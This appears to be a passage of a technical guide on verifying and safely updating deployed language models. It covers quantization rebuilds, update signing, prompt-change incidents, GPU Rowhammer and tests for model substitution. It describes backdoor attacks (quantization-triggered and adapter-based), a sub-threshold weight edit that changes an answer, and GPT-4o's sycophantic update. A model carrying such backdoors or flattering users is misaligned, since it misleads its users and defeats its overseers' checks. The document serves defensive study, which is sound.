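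A checker can sometimes guess the missing details. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files, a four-bit and an eight-bit one for each of four Qwen models. All eight came from a publisher who discloses more than most. Using only the published descriptions and the inputs named in them, Liu and Tsai reproduced one file. They then used the exact recipe from each file's header and set the compiler to round after every operation, which reproduced seven files on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers, and five on Arm processors.

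For the smallest model's four-bit file, which has 335 tensors, the number that matched was:

| Processor and compiler setting | Published description only | Exact recipe added |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, default | 140 | 193 |
| Arm, separate rounding | 260 | 335 |
| x86, either setting | 260 | 335 |

The file that failed on both processors came from an older release of llama.cpp, whose build depended on the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six configurations without finding the right one. The two extra failures on Arm were harmless because each involved one tensor in which blocks of zeros were encoded differently but represented the same values.

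They also tried to recreate one model's importance matrix from the same sample text. The result typically differed from the original by only about 0.005%, but that was enough to change 141 of the 335 tensors in the rebuilt file. A publisher therefore has to supply the matrix itself and its hash, rather than just name the text.

Separate rounding barely reduces quality. On a 1.5-billion-weight model, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 10.744 to 10.750, an increase of 0.06%, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A proposal to make this setting standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

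Liu and Tsai recommend that whoever quantizes a model sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders could then publish their results in a public log, so most users wouldn't need to rebuild the model themselves. One honest rebuilder would be enough to expose an unfaithful copy.

A match wouldn't verify the whole file, though. Liu and Tsai compared only the tensors and took the chat template from the published file, so a poisoned template would have passed. The engineers still have to read the template.

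### When the bytes don't match

If the company's rebuild differs from the volunteer's file, the volunteer may have used a different compiler or tampered with the weights. The engineers could try to tell which from the size of the differences.

Comparing two builds of a model can reveal crude tampering. In Liu and Tsai's main comparison, two untampered four-bit builds differed in 0.22% of weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations of the tensor's weights. Changing a stored number by one step typically changed the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as much. A detector that counted changes above 0.1 standard deviations could spot randomly placed edits once they affected 0.02% of weights, if it was configured for the two set-ups that had produced the files. If it had to allow for several possible set-ups, the detection limit rose to about 0.2%, so two million edits could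 go undetected in the 1.5-billion-weight model.

An attacker with a specific aim needs far fewer changes. A language model scores each possible next token using a row of numbers specific to that token. Liu and Tsai made small changes to a single row, all below the detector's threshold, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. None of their statistical tests could detect it, but an exact comparison would, provided all untampered builds produce identical bytes.

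### Checking a sample of blocks

A checker could save work by rebuilding only some blocks of a file, chosen at random. If *m* of the file's *N* blocks have been altered and the checker tests *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

With 1,000 altered blocks in a million, 3,000 checks give 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. That is only 0.3% of the file.

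The saving shrinks when the attacker changes very little. If ten of the million blocks are altered, the checker must test about 259,000 different blocks to have a 95% chance of finding one. If only one is altered, the checker must test 950,000. A model with eight billion weights, in blocks of 256, has about 31 million blocks. If each token's row has 4,096 numbers, it fills 16 blocks, so the checker would have to rebuild about 17% of the file to have a 95% chance of finding an edit to one row.

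The checker also needs to know that the original numbers are genuine. Verifying a signature over the hash of a whole file requires reading the whole file, so the company would have to download all 16 gigabytes anyway and might as well rebuild everything.

Spot checks are more useful for catching accidents, which often affect many blocks at once. *Occamy-1.0* (2026) averaged two models to make a third, then recalculated a sample of its tensors and required them to match the stored file exactly.

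### Faithful copies of a malicious original

Rebuilding a quantized model from the original weights and getting an exact match doesn't show that the model is safe, because the original weights may be the problem. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, trained models that behaved well at full precision but turned harmful after ordinary GGUF quantization. Anyone who quantized such a model honestly would produce the harmful version, and a rebuild would match it.

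This is possible because many weights round to the same stored number. In the opening section's example, with a step of 0.12, every weight between 0.78 and 0.90 becomes 7. An attacker can adjust weights within such ranges so that the full-precision model looks harmless while its quantized version stays harmful.

At full precision, 99.9% of code samples from the attacked Llama 3.1 8B model were free of detected security flaws, compared with 71.5% for the original model. After four-bit quantization, the attacked model's share fell to 20%. In another test, the share of replies mentioning McDonald's rose from 0.6% to 87%.

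The result can also depend on the type of quantization. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) built a translation model that swapped "friend" and "enemy" after quantization. It swapped 84% of the terms with the eight-bit method the attack targeted, 46% with one four-bit method, and only 5% with two others. A clean result from one quantized version is therefore poor evidence about another.

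The hypothetical company should run its test attacks on the exact GGUF file it will use. It should also run the same prompts through that file and the full-precision original, because a large difference between their outputs would be suspicious.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them can disrupt the attack. Egashira and colleagues found that this restored normal code security, but one model needed ten times as much noise as another, and too much made the models less capable. The noise also changes the file, so rebuilding it requires a record of the exact noise. *ReQOR* (2026) instead repairs the quantized model, using the full-precision model's behaviour on harmless examples as a guide.

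### Adapters

A company can adapt a model to a task by adding an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leaving the original weights unchanged. The most common kind is LoRA, which uses *W* + *BA* in place of a weight matrix *W*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it has nearly 17 million weights, while a 4,096 by 16 matrix *B* and a 16 by 4,096 matrix *A* together have about 131,000.

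An engineer can verify the base model and the adapter separately and still get a harmful combination. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, trained adapters that behaved normally on a full-precision base but gave the attacker's answer to certain inputs when somebody quantized that base. The attacker didn't need to alter the base. These are the shares of targeted inputs that got the attacker's answer, with the quantized results averaged over five methods:

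| Task | Full-precision base | Quantized base, separate adapter | Adapter merged in, then quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether content is safe | 7% | 75% | 54% |
| Judging the tone of financial text | 1% | 99% | 43% |
| Choosing which function to call | 0% | 94% | 63% |

The harmless adapter also made the first mistake 7% of the time at full precision, so the attack left no sign there. Merging the adapter into the base before quantizing weakened the attack but didn't stop it. Two of the adapters also worked on GGUF bases, with success rates of 44% and 55%, although Li and colleagues hadn't trained them for that format.

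The defence is a paired audit that tests the adapter on the same questions, with known answers, using both the full-precision base and the quantized one. It counts the answers that change from right to wrong and rejects the adapter if any category has too many such changes. The audit caught the malicious adapters 99–100% of the time and wrongly rejected harmless ones at most 4% of the time.

However, the attacks used to test it were broad. The limits were 12.5% of a category in the content test and 50% in the other two, so an adapter that gave wrong answers about only one supplier could easily stay below them. The company would have to include questions about the decisions it most needs to protect, such as payments.

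### Fine-tuned and merged models

Fine-tuning is much harder to repeat than quantization, because each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A checker needs the data in its original order, the settings, the random numbers and the optimizer's internal state. The hardware also affects the result, as described in the last section. The language model *OPEN-1B* (2026) was trained with operations specially written to avoid this hardware effect, so anyone can repeat any step of its training and get identical results. These operations made its main calculations several times slower than usual.

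A customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model can check part of the work. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) describe a method for this in *ReplayAudit*. The provider saves the full training state at intervals and commits to its records before learning which steps the customer will check. The customer then repeats those steps from the nearest saved state. Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights.

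Random checks have the same weakness here as with blocks. If a provider falsifies one of 200 steps, a random check of ten steps will include it only 5% of the time. With ten false steps, the chance of including at least one rises to 41%. Xia and colleagues also tried concentrating on steps with unusual reported figures. This cut the audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate. But when the provider had skipped updates, it took 38% longer than random checking, and a real customer wouldn't know which kind of tampering to expect.

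Another method is a cryptographic proof of training, such as those in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), which can keep the data private but takes considerable computation to produce. Neither method shows that the agreed training was harmless. In *Watch your steps* (2025), Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues built models that seemed benign until a user fine-tuned them on ordinary data. If the company fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own contracts, it should repeat its test attacks afterwards.

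Merged models, which combine the weights of several others, are easier to check. Most merging methods are close to a weighted average, so anyone who has the parent models and the exact settings can recalculate the result. For this reason, *MergePipe* (2026) keeps a manifest that links each merge to its plan.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a finding that over 60% of models on Hugging Face document no parent, and the hub doesn't verify the parents that publishers do name. The paper's tool compares samples of weights. On a scale where 1 means the weights point in the same direction, a four-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model. The tool also recovered the proportions of one merge to within 0.011. Such comparisons give good evidence of where a model came from, but a copy could still score 0.998 after an edit to one token's row,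 and the paper doesn't claim that the tool can withstand deliberate evasion.

### Relying on signed provenance

When nobody can rebuild a model, a company has to rely on the maker's claims about it. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that makers sign claims about the data, code, software versions and scan results, and tie each claim to the hash of the finished file. The company's software would check these claims, then allow the model, block it, or quarantine it until a person reviews it. Hardware attestation could strengthen a claim about quantization by showing that an approved program ran on the stated inputs.

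Tan and colleagues haven't yet measured how well their system works. Signed claims also have the limits described in the last section, but they give an investigator a named signer and a specific statement to check, which is more than most GGUF files provide today.

Under this scheme, the volunteer's file would go into quarantine because it has no signed record. The engineers could try to rebuild it, but it would be simpler to download the developer's signed release and quantize that themselves. Some developers publish compressed versions of their own models. IBM, for example, has an automated process that converts its Granite models to GGUF, tests them and publishes them on Hugging Face. If the developer also signs the compressed file, the signature covers the bytes that the company runs.

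## Delivering model updates safely and undoing them

Once the company has a file whose signature covers the exact bytes it runs, it still has to get that file onto the server, replace it some months later, and go back if the replacement turns out to be worse. A secure update has four properties:

- Authentic: the files are exactly the ones their publisher released.
- Current: they belong to the newest approved version.
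- Authorized: somebody entitled to change the system approved this change.
- Reversible: the company can quickly return to an earlier version.

An update can have any three of these and still fail. If an attacker swaps the model on its way to the server, it doesn't help that the engineers approved the newest release and kept the old one. An attacker could also deliver last year's release, which the developer signed and the company once approved, but has a flaw that is now public. An employee might put a genuine, new model into service without approval. Or the newest release might be genuine and approved but give bad answers after the engineers have deleted the previous version.

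### Separate keys for separate jobs

A plain signature provides the first property. The Update Framework, or TUF, also provides the second and helps with the third. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues designed it because most update systems at the time failed completely if an attacker obtained one trusted key (*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, 2010). In 2008, for example, an attacker used Red Hat's signing system to sign malicious versions of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to other machines. Red Hat believed the key itself was safe inside special hardware, but it had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting those packages.

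TUF divides the work among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own small file, which carries a version number and an expiry date. The invented company could set up an update server for its approved releases like this:

| Role | What its file states | Keys needed to sign | File expires after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Which keys count for each role, and how many must sign | 2 of 3, offline | 2 years |
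| Targets | The size and hash of every approved file | 2 of 3, offline | 4 months |
| Snapshot | The current version number of the targets file and any further lists | 1, offline | 4 months |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the current snapshot file | 1, online | 2 days |

Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring at least two signatures for the root and targets roles, even if a role has only two keys, and accepting a single key for each of the other roles. The keys need to be kept in separate places, because three keys on one laptop are as easy to steal as one. The timestamp key is the most exposed, since a program has to use it every day.

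The assistant's server starts with a trusted copy of the root file. At each check for updates, it follows these steps from The Update Framework's current specification:

1. It looks for a newer root file. It accepts one only if the version number is exactly one higher and enough keys from both the old file and the new one have signed it.
2. It downloads the timestamp file and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
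3. If there is a new snapshot file, it downloads that, compares the hash with the one in the timestamp file, and makes the same checks.
4. It downloads the targets file whose version number the snapshot gives, and checks that too.
5. It downloads the model and the other approved files, and compares their hashes with those in the targets file.

### Four attacks on one update

Suppose the engineers have just released version 8 of the targets file, which lists a new model and a new chat template.

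In a rollback attack, somebody who controls the update server offers version 7 again after the assistant's server has installed version 8. The old signatures are all still valid, but the assistant's server stores the last version numbers it accepted, so it rejects lower ones and reports a possible attack. A newly installed server has no stored numbers to compare and has to rely on the expiry dates. The old timestamp file expired two days after the company signed it.

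In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending the files the server already has, which prevents it from detecting version 8. This looks normal for the first two days, because most checks find no update. Then the timestamp file expires, the attacker can't sign a new one, and the server reports the problem. Samuel and colleagues warn that an attacker who can also change the server's clock could prolong the freeze.

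A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases. The hashes prevent this when a single targets file lists every file. But TUF also allows separate lists, and the company might let its security team sign one for the system prompt. An attacker could then offer the new model with an old system prompt that permitted e-mail to outside addresses, and both lists would have valid signatures. The server would still reject the old list because its version number doesn't match the one in the snapshot file.

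The damage from stolen keys depends on which ones the attacker has. These are Samuel and colleagues' results for an attacker who can also answer the server's requests:

| Keys stolen | Malicious model? | Freeze? | Mixed versions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until another file expires | No |
| Snapshot | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and snapshot | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
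| Enough targets keys | No | No | No |
| Timestamp, snapshot and enough targets keys | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Enough root keys | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Two targets keys alone don't let an attacker install anything, because the server also needs a snapshot and a timestamp that lead to the attacker's list. However, some publishers have a program automatically sign both for whatever appears on the update server, so the attacker only has to upload a list and wait. The company should therefore have a person sign each snapshot.

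If somebody steals the timestamp key, the holders of the root keys sign a new root file that lists a replacement key. The thief may already have signed a timestamp file with a very high version number, so that every later legitimate file looks like a rollback. TUF calls this a fast-forward attack. To recover, the server deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files whenever the key for either one changes.

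TUF's rollback check still lets engineers undo an update by reinstalling an older model, because TUF numbers the signed lists, not the models. To go back, the engineers put the old model's hash in version 9 of the targets file and sign it. The server accepts this file, and an attacker without the keys can't produce one.

TUF protects only the delivery. Samuel and colleagues assume that the publisher's internal processes are secure, so if two engineers sign a bad model, TUF will still deliver it. Programmers can also get the checks wrong. According to Vulners, a database of security flaws, the go-tuf software did not check correctly for rollback attacks until version 0.3.0, so attackers could make its users install old versions with known flaws.

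### What model hubs and serving tools offer

Model hubs and serving tools provide only a few of these protections, and signature checks are still mostly manual. Hugging Face keeps each model's past revisions, and a company that packages a model as a container image can request it by hash. Kliukovkin's proposed check for KServe could also require a specific hash, but it leaves rollback protection an open question and doesn't yet handle Hugging Face's changeable revisions well.

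The size of the snapshot file is one obstacle to using TUF on a whole hub. When Samuel and colleagues tried TUF on PyPI, which then had about 8,000 libraries, the file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed. At the same size per entry, a hub with 3.27 million model repositories would need an uncompressed file of about 600 MB, which would change with every upload. The current specification requires only version numbers in the file, not hashes, which would make it smaller, but it would probably still be too large to download at every check. The invented company has only a handful of files, so it doesn't have this problem.

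### Names that change hands

Most programs request a model by its owner's name and the model's name, then download whatever is currently published there. In 2025, Unit 42 showed how reused names can make this dangerous. In its fictional example, an organization called DentalAI publishes a model that detects cavities. Another company then buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so existing software keeps working. If DentalAI's old account is deleted, anyone can register its name. Once someone does, the redirect stops, and the same software downloads the new account's model without interruption.

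When an owner deletes an account without moving its models, downloads fail until somebody takes over the account's name, so users at least have a chance to notice.

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services that offer models from Hugging Face, both still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts. For each service, Unit 42 researchers registered one abandoned account name, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them, and gained access to the machines that ran it. A customer could have chosen such a model from the cloud company's own catalogue without visiting Hugging Face. Unit 42 also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models under account names that someone else could register. Google now scans daily for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment.

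Pinning a revision prevents the swap. The engineer adds one exact revision to the request:

```
from_pretrained("DentalAI/toothfAIry", revision="abcdef1234567890")
```

The identifier is a hash of the revision, so the new owner's model can't match it and the download fails. Pinning also protects against later changes by the original owner, such as the chat template that Mir2k altered after upload. Pinning to a label such as "v2" would not give this protection, as the Trivy attack showed.

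A server pinned to one model version does not receive later fixes, so an engineer should check for new releases every month and change the pin only after testing one. Unit 42 also recommends scanning important models and then copying them to storage that the company controls. The company's server would then keep working even if the repository disappeared.

### Changing the system prompt

An update can change a model's behaviour without touching its weights. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI called the change unauthorized and acknowledged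 that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process.

Only authorization failed here. The prompt was the current version, it came from inside xAI, and xAI could change it back. A signature check on the weights would have passed throughout.

It was also the second such incident in about three months. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump were spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025). One person could apparently still alter the prompt after the February incident.

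xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers. The second measure seems the most important. The other two help people notice a bad change, but usually after it has reached users. Publication also relies on xAI putting the real prompt on GitHub.

The invented company can list its system prompt in the targets file, so that any change needs two signatures. The server would have to check the prompt's hash each time it loads the prompt, and no single administrator should be able to switch that check off. The file should also list the chat template, the sampling settings, the tool permissions and the detectors' thresholds, because a change to any of them can alter what the assistant does.

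### Releasing to a few people first

An authentic, current and authorized update can still be bad. The usual precaution, after the regression tests described earlier, is a staged release. Engineers send a small share of requests to the new version, compare its results with the old version's, and increase the share only if nothing looks wrong. They should decide in advance what result would make them stop, because people are tempted to explain away bad results when everyone is waiting for a release.

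Suppose staff mark 2% of the old version's replies as bad. The new version gets 1% of requests, or 1,000 a day, so the engineers expect about 20 bad marks a day. They agree to stop the rollout if there are 34 or more in a day. If the new version is no worse than the old one, that will happen on only about 0.2% of days. If its rate of bad replies is twice as high, they will stop the rollout on the first day about 85% of the time.

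The rule is nearly useless against a small decline. A rise from 2% to 2.2% adds two bad marks a day, and the engineers would need about 44,000 requests to distinguish it clearly from chance. That would take 44 days at 1% of traffic, but less than a day at 50%. A staged release therefore catches severe faults while few people are exposed to them, and subtle ones only after many people are. (These figures also assume that requests are independent, so a few employees who complain about everything could upset them.)

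### An update that users liked

OpenAI had most of these checks in place when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how it passed the company's review:

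| Check before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Did not block the release | They concentrated on harm by malicious users |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model was slightly off | Nobody explicitly named sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it | Its measures did not show sycophancy in enough detail |

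The user trial couldn't provide independent evidence because OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, then judged the result by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please people would do well in such a trial. OpenAI also believes that several changes, which had each looked beneficial when tested separately, may have combined to cause the problem. The finished version of an update therefore needs to be tested even if each part has been.

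The only warning was the experts' unease, which OpenAI overruled because the numbers were good. OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision and said it will block releases over concerns about behaviour even when it can't measure them precisely. The invented company could adopt a simple version of this rule, in which two objections from experienced testers stop a release until somebody has explained them.

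The release took about a day, from Thursday 24 April to Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. The speed of a prompt edit made it useful here, but also makes unauthorized prompt changes dangerous. An emergency edit should still need a second person's approval, which need not take more than a few minutes.

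### Faults outside the model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults in the software and settings used to serve its Claude models, though the models themselves had not changed.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers greatly increased the share of misdirected requests, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others saw nothing unusual.

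A second fault, on 25 August, occasionally made the model produce tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third sometimes made the software drop the most probable next token. Engineers had added a workaround for a similar problem in December 2024. In August they fixed what they believed was the cause and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on.

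Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests, made spot checks, and released changes to small groups first. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The first fault was also too rare for them to detect. If a test has 1,000 questions and the model normally gets 90% right, the score varies by about one percentage point by chance. Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong server would lower the score by less than one point, even if the model got all of them wrong.

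User reports were more informative but hard to interpret, because three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the routine change made that day. A single log of every change, including those that seem unrelated to the model, would make that connection easier to spot. Anthropic said it would also run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

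A similar problem occurred in 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that three product changes caused it and that the weights were again unaffected. First, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster. Its tests had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, but users soon complained. Second, Anthropic changed the software to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to an idle session. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful. Third, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to shorten answers, which made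 the model's code worse in combination with other prompt changes. Anthropic wrote that neither its staff's use nor its tests reproduced the problems at first.

| Change | Introduced | Fixed or undone | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude requests sent to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September (first fix) | 30 |
| Claude's misplaced characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
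| Claude's dropped tokens | 26 August 2025 | 4 September (first model), 12 September (second) | 9–17 |
| Claude Code's lower reasoning default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code's prompt for shorter answers | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

One of the two longest-lasting problems affected very few requests at first, and the other came from a change Anthropic had made deliberately after testing it. Undoing a change is usually quick, so most of the delay comes from working out which change caused the problem.

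### Preparing to go back

The invented company can keep its last two releases on the server, since its model files are small. It should store the template, system prompt, settings and detectors with each model and restore them together. Otherwise an activation probe may no longer match the model, or the old model may run with a new system prompt, a combination nobody has tested. The engineers should practise restoring the previous release on a quiet day, so that they don't discover a missing file during an emergency.

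Sometimes the previous release has the same fault. If a developer discovers bad data in an early stage of training, every model built from that stage may be affected. C2PA, an industry group that sets standards for recording the origin of digital content, suggests in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* recording the earlier checkpoint and training data used to make each version. A company could use these records to find a release that predates the problem.

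### Fast fixes and slow tests

Attackers can exploit a security flaw while the company tests the fix. A staged release adds to the delay, because a fix that reaches 1% of requests on the first day leaves the other 99% exposed.

Testing an update for another day is worthwhile only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm from waiting. Suppose another day of testing a security fix has a 2% chance of finding a fault that would cost the company $10,000, which makes the day worth about $200. If leaving the flaw open that day carries a 0.1% chance of a break-in costing $1 million, the delay costs about $1,000, so the company should install the fix. If the update is a new model that is only slightly better at summarizing contracts, waiting costs almost nothing, and two weeks of testing would be reasonable.

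Longer testing also helps only if the tests can detect the fault. OpenAI could have run the same automated tests on GPT-4o for another month and got the same good results, and no test of Claude's weights would have revealed that requests were going to the wrong servers. For faults like these, close monitoring and fast rollback help more than a longer wait before release.

The company could therefore install a small fix to the serving software the same day, after checking that the old attack fails and the assistant still works. New weights should go through the full set of tests and a staged release. Both should need two signatures, however urgent the fix, since the October attack on LiteLLM came in a week when LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule.

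The company can also reduce the danger before a fix is ready. If researchers announce a new way to make the assistant send documents to strangers, an administrator can immediately turn off the e-mail tool and leave it off until engineers have tested the update.

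## Checking which model is actually running

A hash check covers a file on disk. The model that answers a request is a copy of that file in GPU memory, and the copy can change after the server loads it. Checking is harder for a company that rents a model from a hosting provider, because it sees only the replies and never the file or the memory.

### When memory changes after loading

Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. Reading one row of a chip rapidly and repeatedly can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets someone who can only run ordinary programs on a machine alter data that belongs to somebody else.

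Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to do this on a separate graphics card. They produced eight bit flips on an NVIDIA A6000 and used such flips to damage five image-recognition models. A single flip reduced accuracy by 56% to 80%, depending on the model.

One flipped bit can do this much harm because a 16-bit weight uses five of its bits for an exponent. Flipping the highest of those five turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768, which then dominates every sum it enters. In a four-bit GGUF model, flipping the top bit of a stored number moves one weight by only eight steps. But the step sizes depend on 16-bit numbers, and a flip in one of those would distort a whole block of weights.

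The attack worked only if the attacker shared a GPU with the victim and error correction was off. NVIDIA recommends turning error correction on, but *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) showed that this is no longer enough on the same type of card. Error correction repairs one flipped bit in a small group and detects two. The new method caused over 7,000 times as many flips as the first, so two or three sometimes fell in the same group. Even with error correction on, the card had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each error disabled it until a reset. The paper also showed that an attacker could take control of the machine.

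The invented company is a poor target because nobody else runs programs on its GPU. It could still hash the weights in GPU memory every hour, or send the model a few fixed questions with randomness turned off and compare the answers with stored ones. The second check requires less software but could miss a bit flip that affects only unusual requests.

### A cheaper model at the same price

Now suppose the company outgrows its machines and rents an open-weight model with 70 billion weights from a hosting provider. To save money, the provider secretly answers some requests with an 8-billion-weight model from the same family, but charges full price for all of them.

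A provider could secretly substitute another model for 10% of everybody's requests, or for every request from 10% of its customers. An outside auditor with one account would have a 90% chance of missing the second kind of cheating, because that account would always get the real model. The auditor would need 29 randomly chosen accounts for a 95% chance of including a cheated one. A customer company can test its own account. But Cai, Shi and colleagues point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that a provider could also recognize likely tests, such as well-known benchmark questions, and send only those to the real model.

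Substitution happens, at least among unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that about 46% of these resellers' endpoints (the addresses where they offer a model) failed an identity check, according to *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026). One endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

Asking a model what it is doesn't help much. Cai and colleagues found that models often gave the right family name but gave correct details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A provider can also use the system prompt to instruct a model to give another name.

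### A report signed by the processor

Hardware attestation lets a customer check a remote machine before sending it anything:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. As the server starts, each program hashes the next one before running it. The processor keeps these hashes, called measurements, where later software can add to them but not replace them.
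3. The customer's software sends a random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the random number and a new public key. The secret half of that key stays in a protected part of the machine.
5. The customer's software checks the signature and compares the measurements with published values for the approved software.
6. If they match, it encrypts its requests with the new public key. A customer who supplied encrypted weights would also release the key to them at this point.

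The measurements may cover only the software. For the report to identify the model too, the approved software has to hash the weights and either add the hash to the report or reject any weights whose hash doesn't match the expected one.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, uses attestation for AI requests that Apple devices send to Apple's servers. Apple publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, and a device encrypts its request only for servers whose measurements appear there. To run a special version for a few users, Apple would have to list it in the log, where outside researchers could find it.

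NVIDIA's confidential computing, introduced with the H100 generation, covers GPUs in other companies' data centres. The GPU exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine, an isolated part of the server that the hosting provider's administrators can't read. The GPU signs its own report, so the customer has to check that as well as the main processor's report. Intel has specified a similar link between its protected virtual machines and GPUs, but Spoczynski and Melara still listed hardware attestation as a future capability of their Intel-based system.

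Attestation would stop both kinds of cheating in the example. If the company encrypts every request so that only a server whose report includes the right weights can decrypt it, the provider can't pass the request to a server running the smaller model. The company's software has to check every server it uses, though, because one check on the day the contract starts wouldn't cover later requests.

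The customer still has to trust the processor's manufacturer, the secrecy of the signing keys and the quality of the approved software. Physical access is the weakest point, since the suspect owns the machines. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that places a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract signing keys and forge reports, which also let them run AI work on NVIDIA GPUs without the promised protection. A large cloud company would risk a lot by tampering with its own servers this way, but an obscure reseller might not.

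The 2026 Rowhammer results are less directly relevant because the team tested workstation cards that lack NVIDIA's confidential mode. But the results still show a limit of the start-up measurements, which record what the server loaded and would not change if a bit flipped later.

### Comparing two sets of replies

A customer can also look for substitution without special hardware, by testing whether the provider's replies and replies from a trusted copy of the model could have come from the same source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, introduced the standard version of this test. The tester sends the same prompts to both several times, then counts the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same character. The distance between the sets is

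average similarity within set A + average similarity within set B − 2 × average similarity between A and B

If replies match at 60 positions on average within each set but at only 54 between sets, the distance is 60 + 60 − (2 × 54) = 12. To check whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the replies into two random sets, recalculates the distance, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance of 12 or more, the test flags the provider.

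Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts and about ten replies to each. It detected changes such as quantization and watermarking with a median power of 77.4%, where power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Its power to detect the swapping of one model for another was 100%, except within the Llama family. It distinguished the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 from the 70-billion-weight one only 75% of the time, even though every reply came from the wrong model.

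In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit, and flagged 11. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and notes that no provider saw the results before publication.)

A flag doesn't prove that the provider cheated, because honest providers run the same model in different ways. They choose different temperatures, which control how randomly the software picks tokens, and some add a system prompt or discourage repetition. They also use different hardware. Zhang and colleagues compared 15 pairs of providers offering the same model and found detectable differences in 14, which they attribute to quantization and differences in low-level GPU code.

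The hard case is therefore to detect a few substituted replies among many honest but slightly unusual ones. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, came closest to solving it. Their idea is that a provider's settings shift all its replies a little, while a substitute model makes some replies very odd. They run each reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model and calculate

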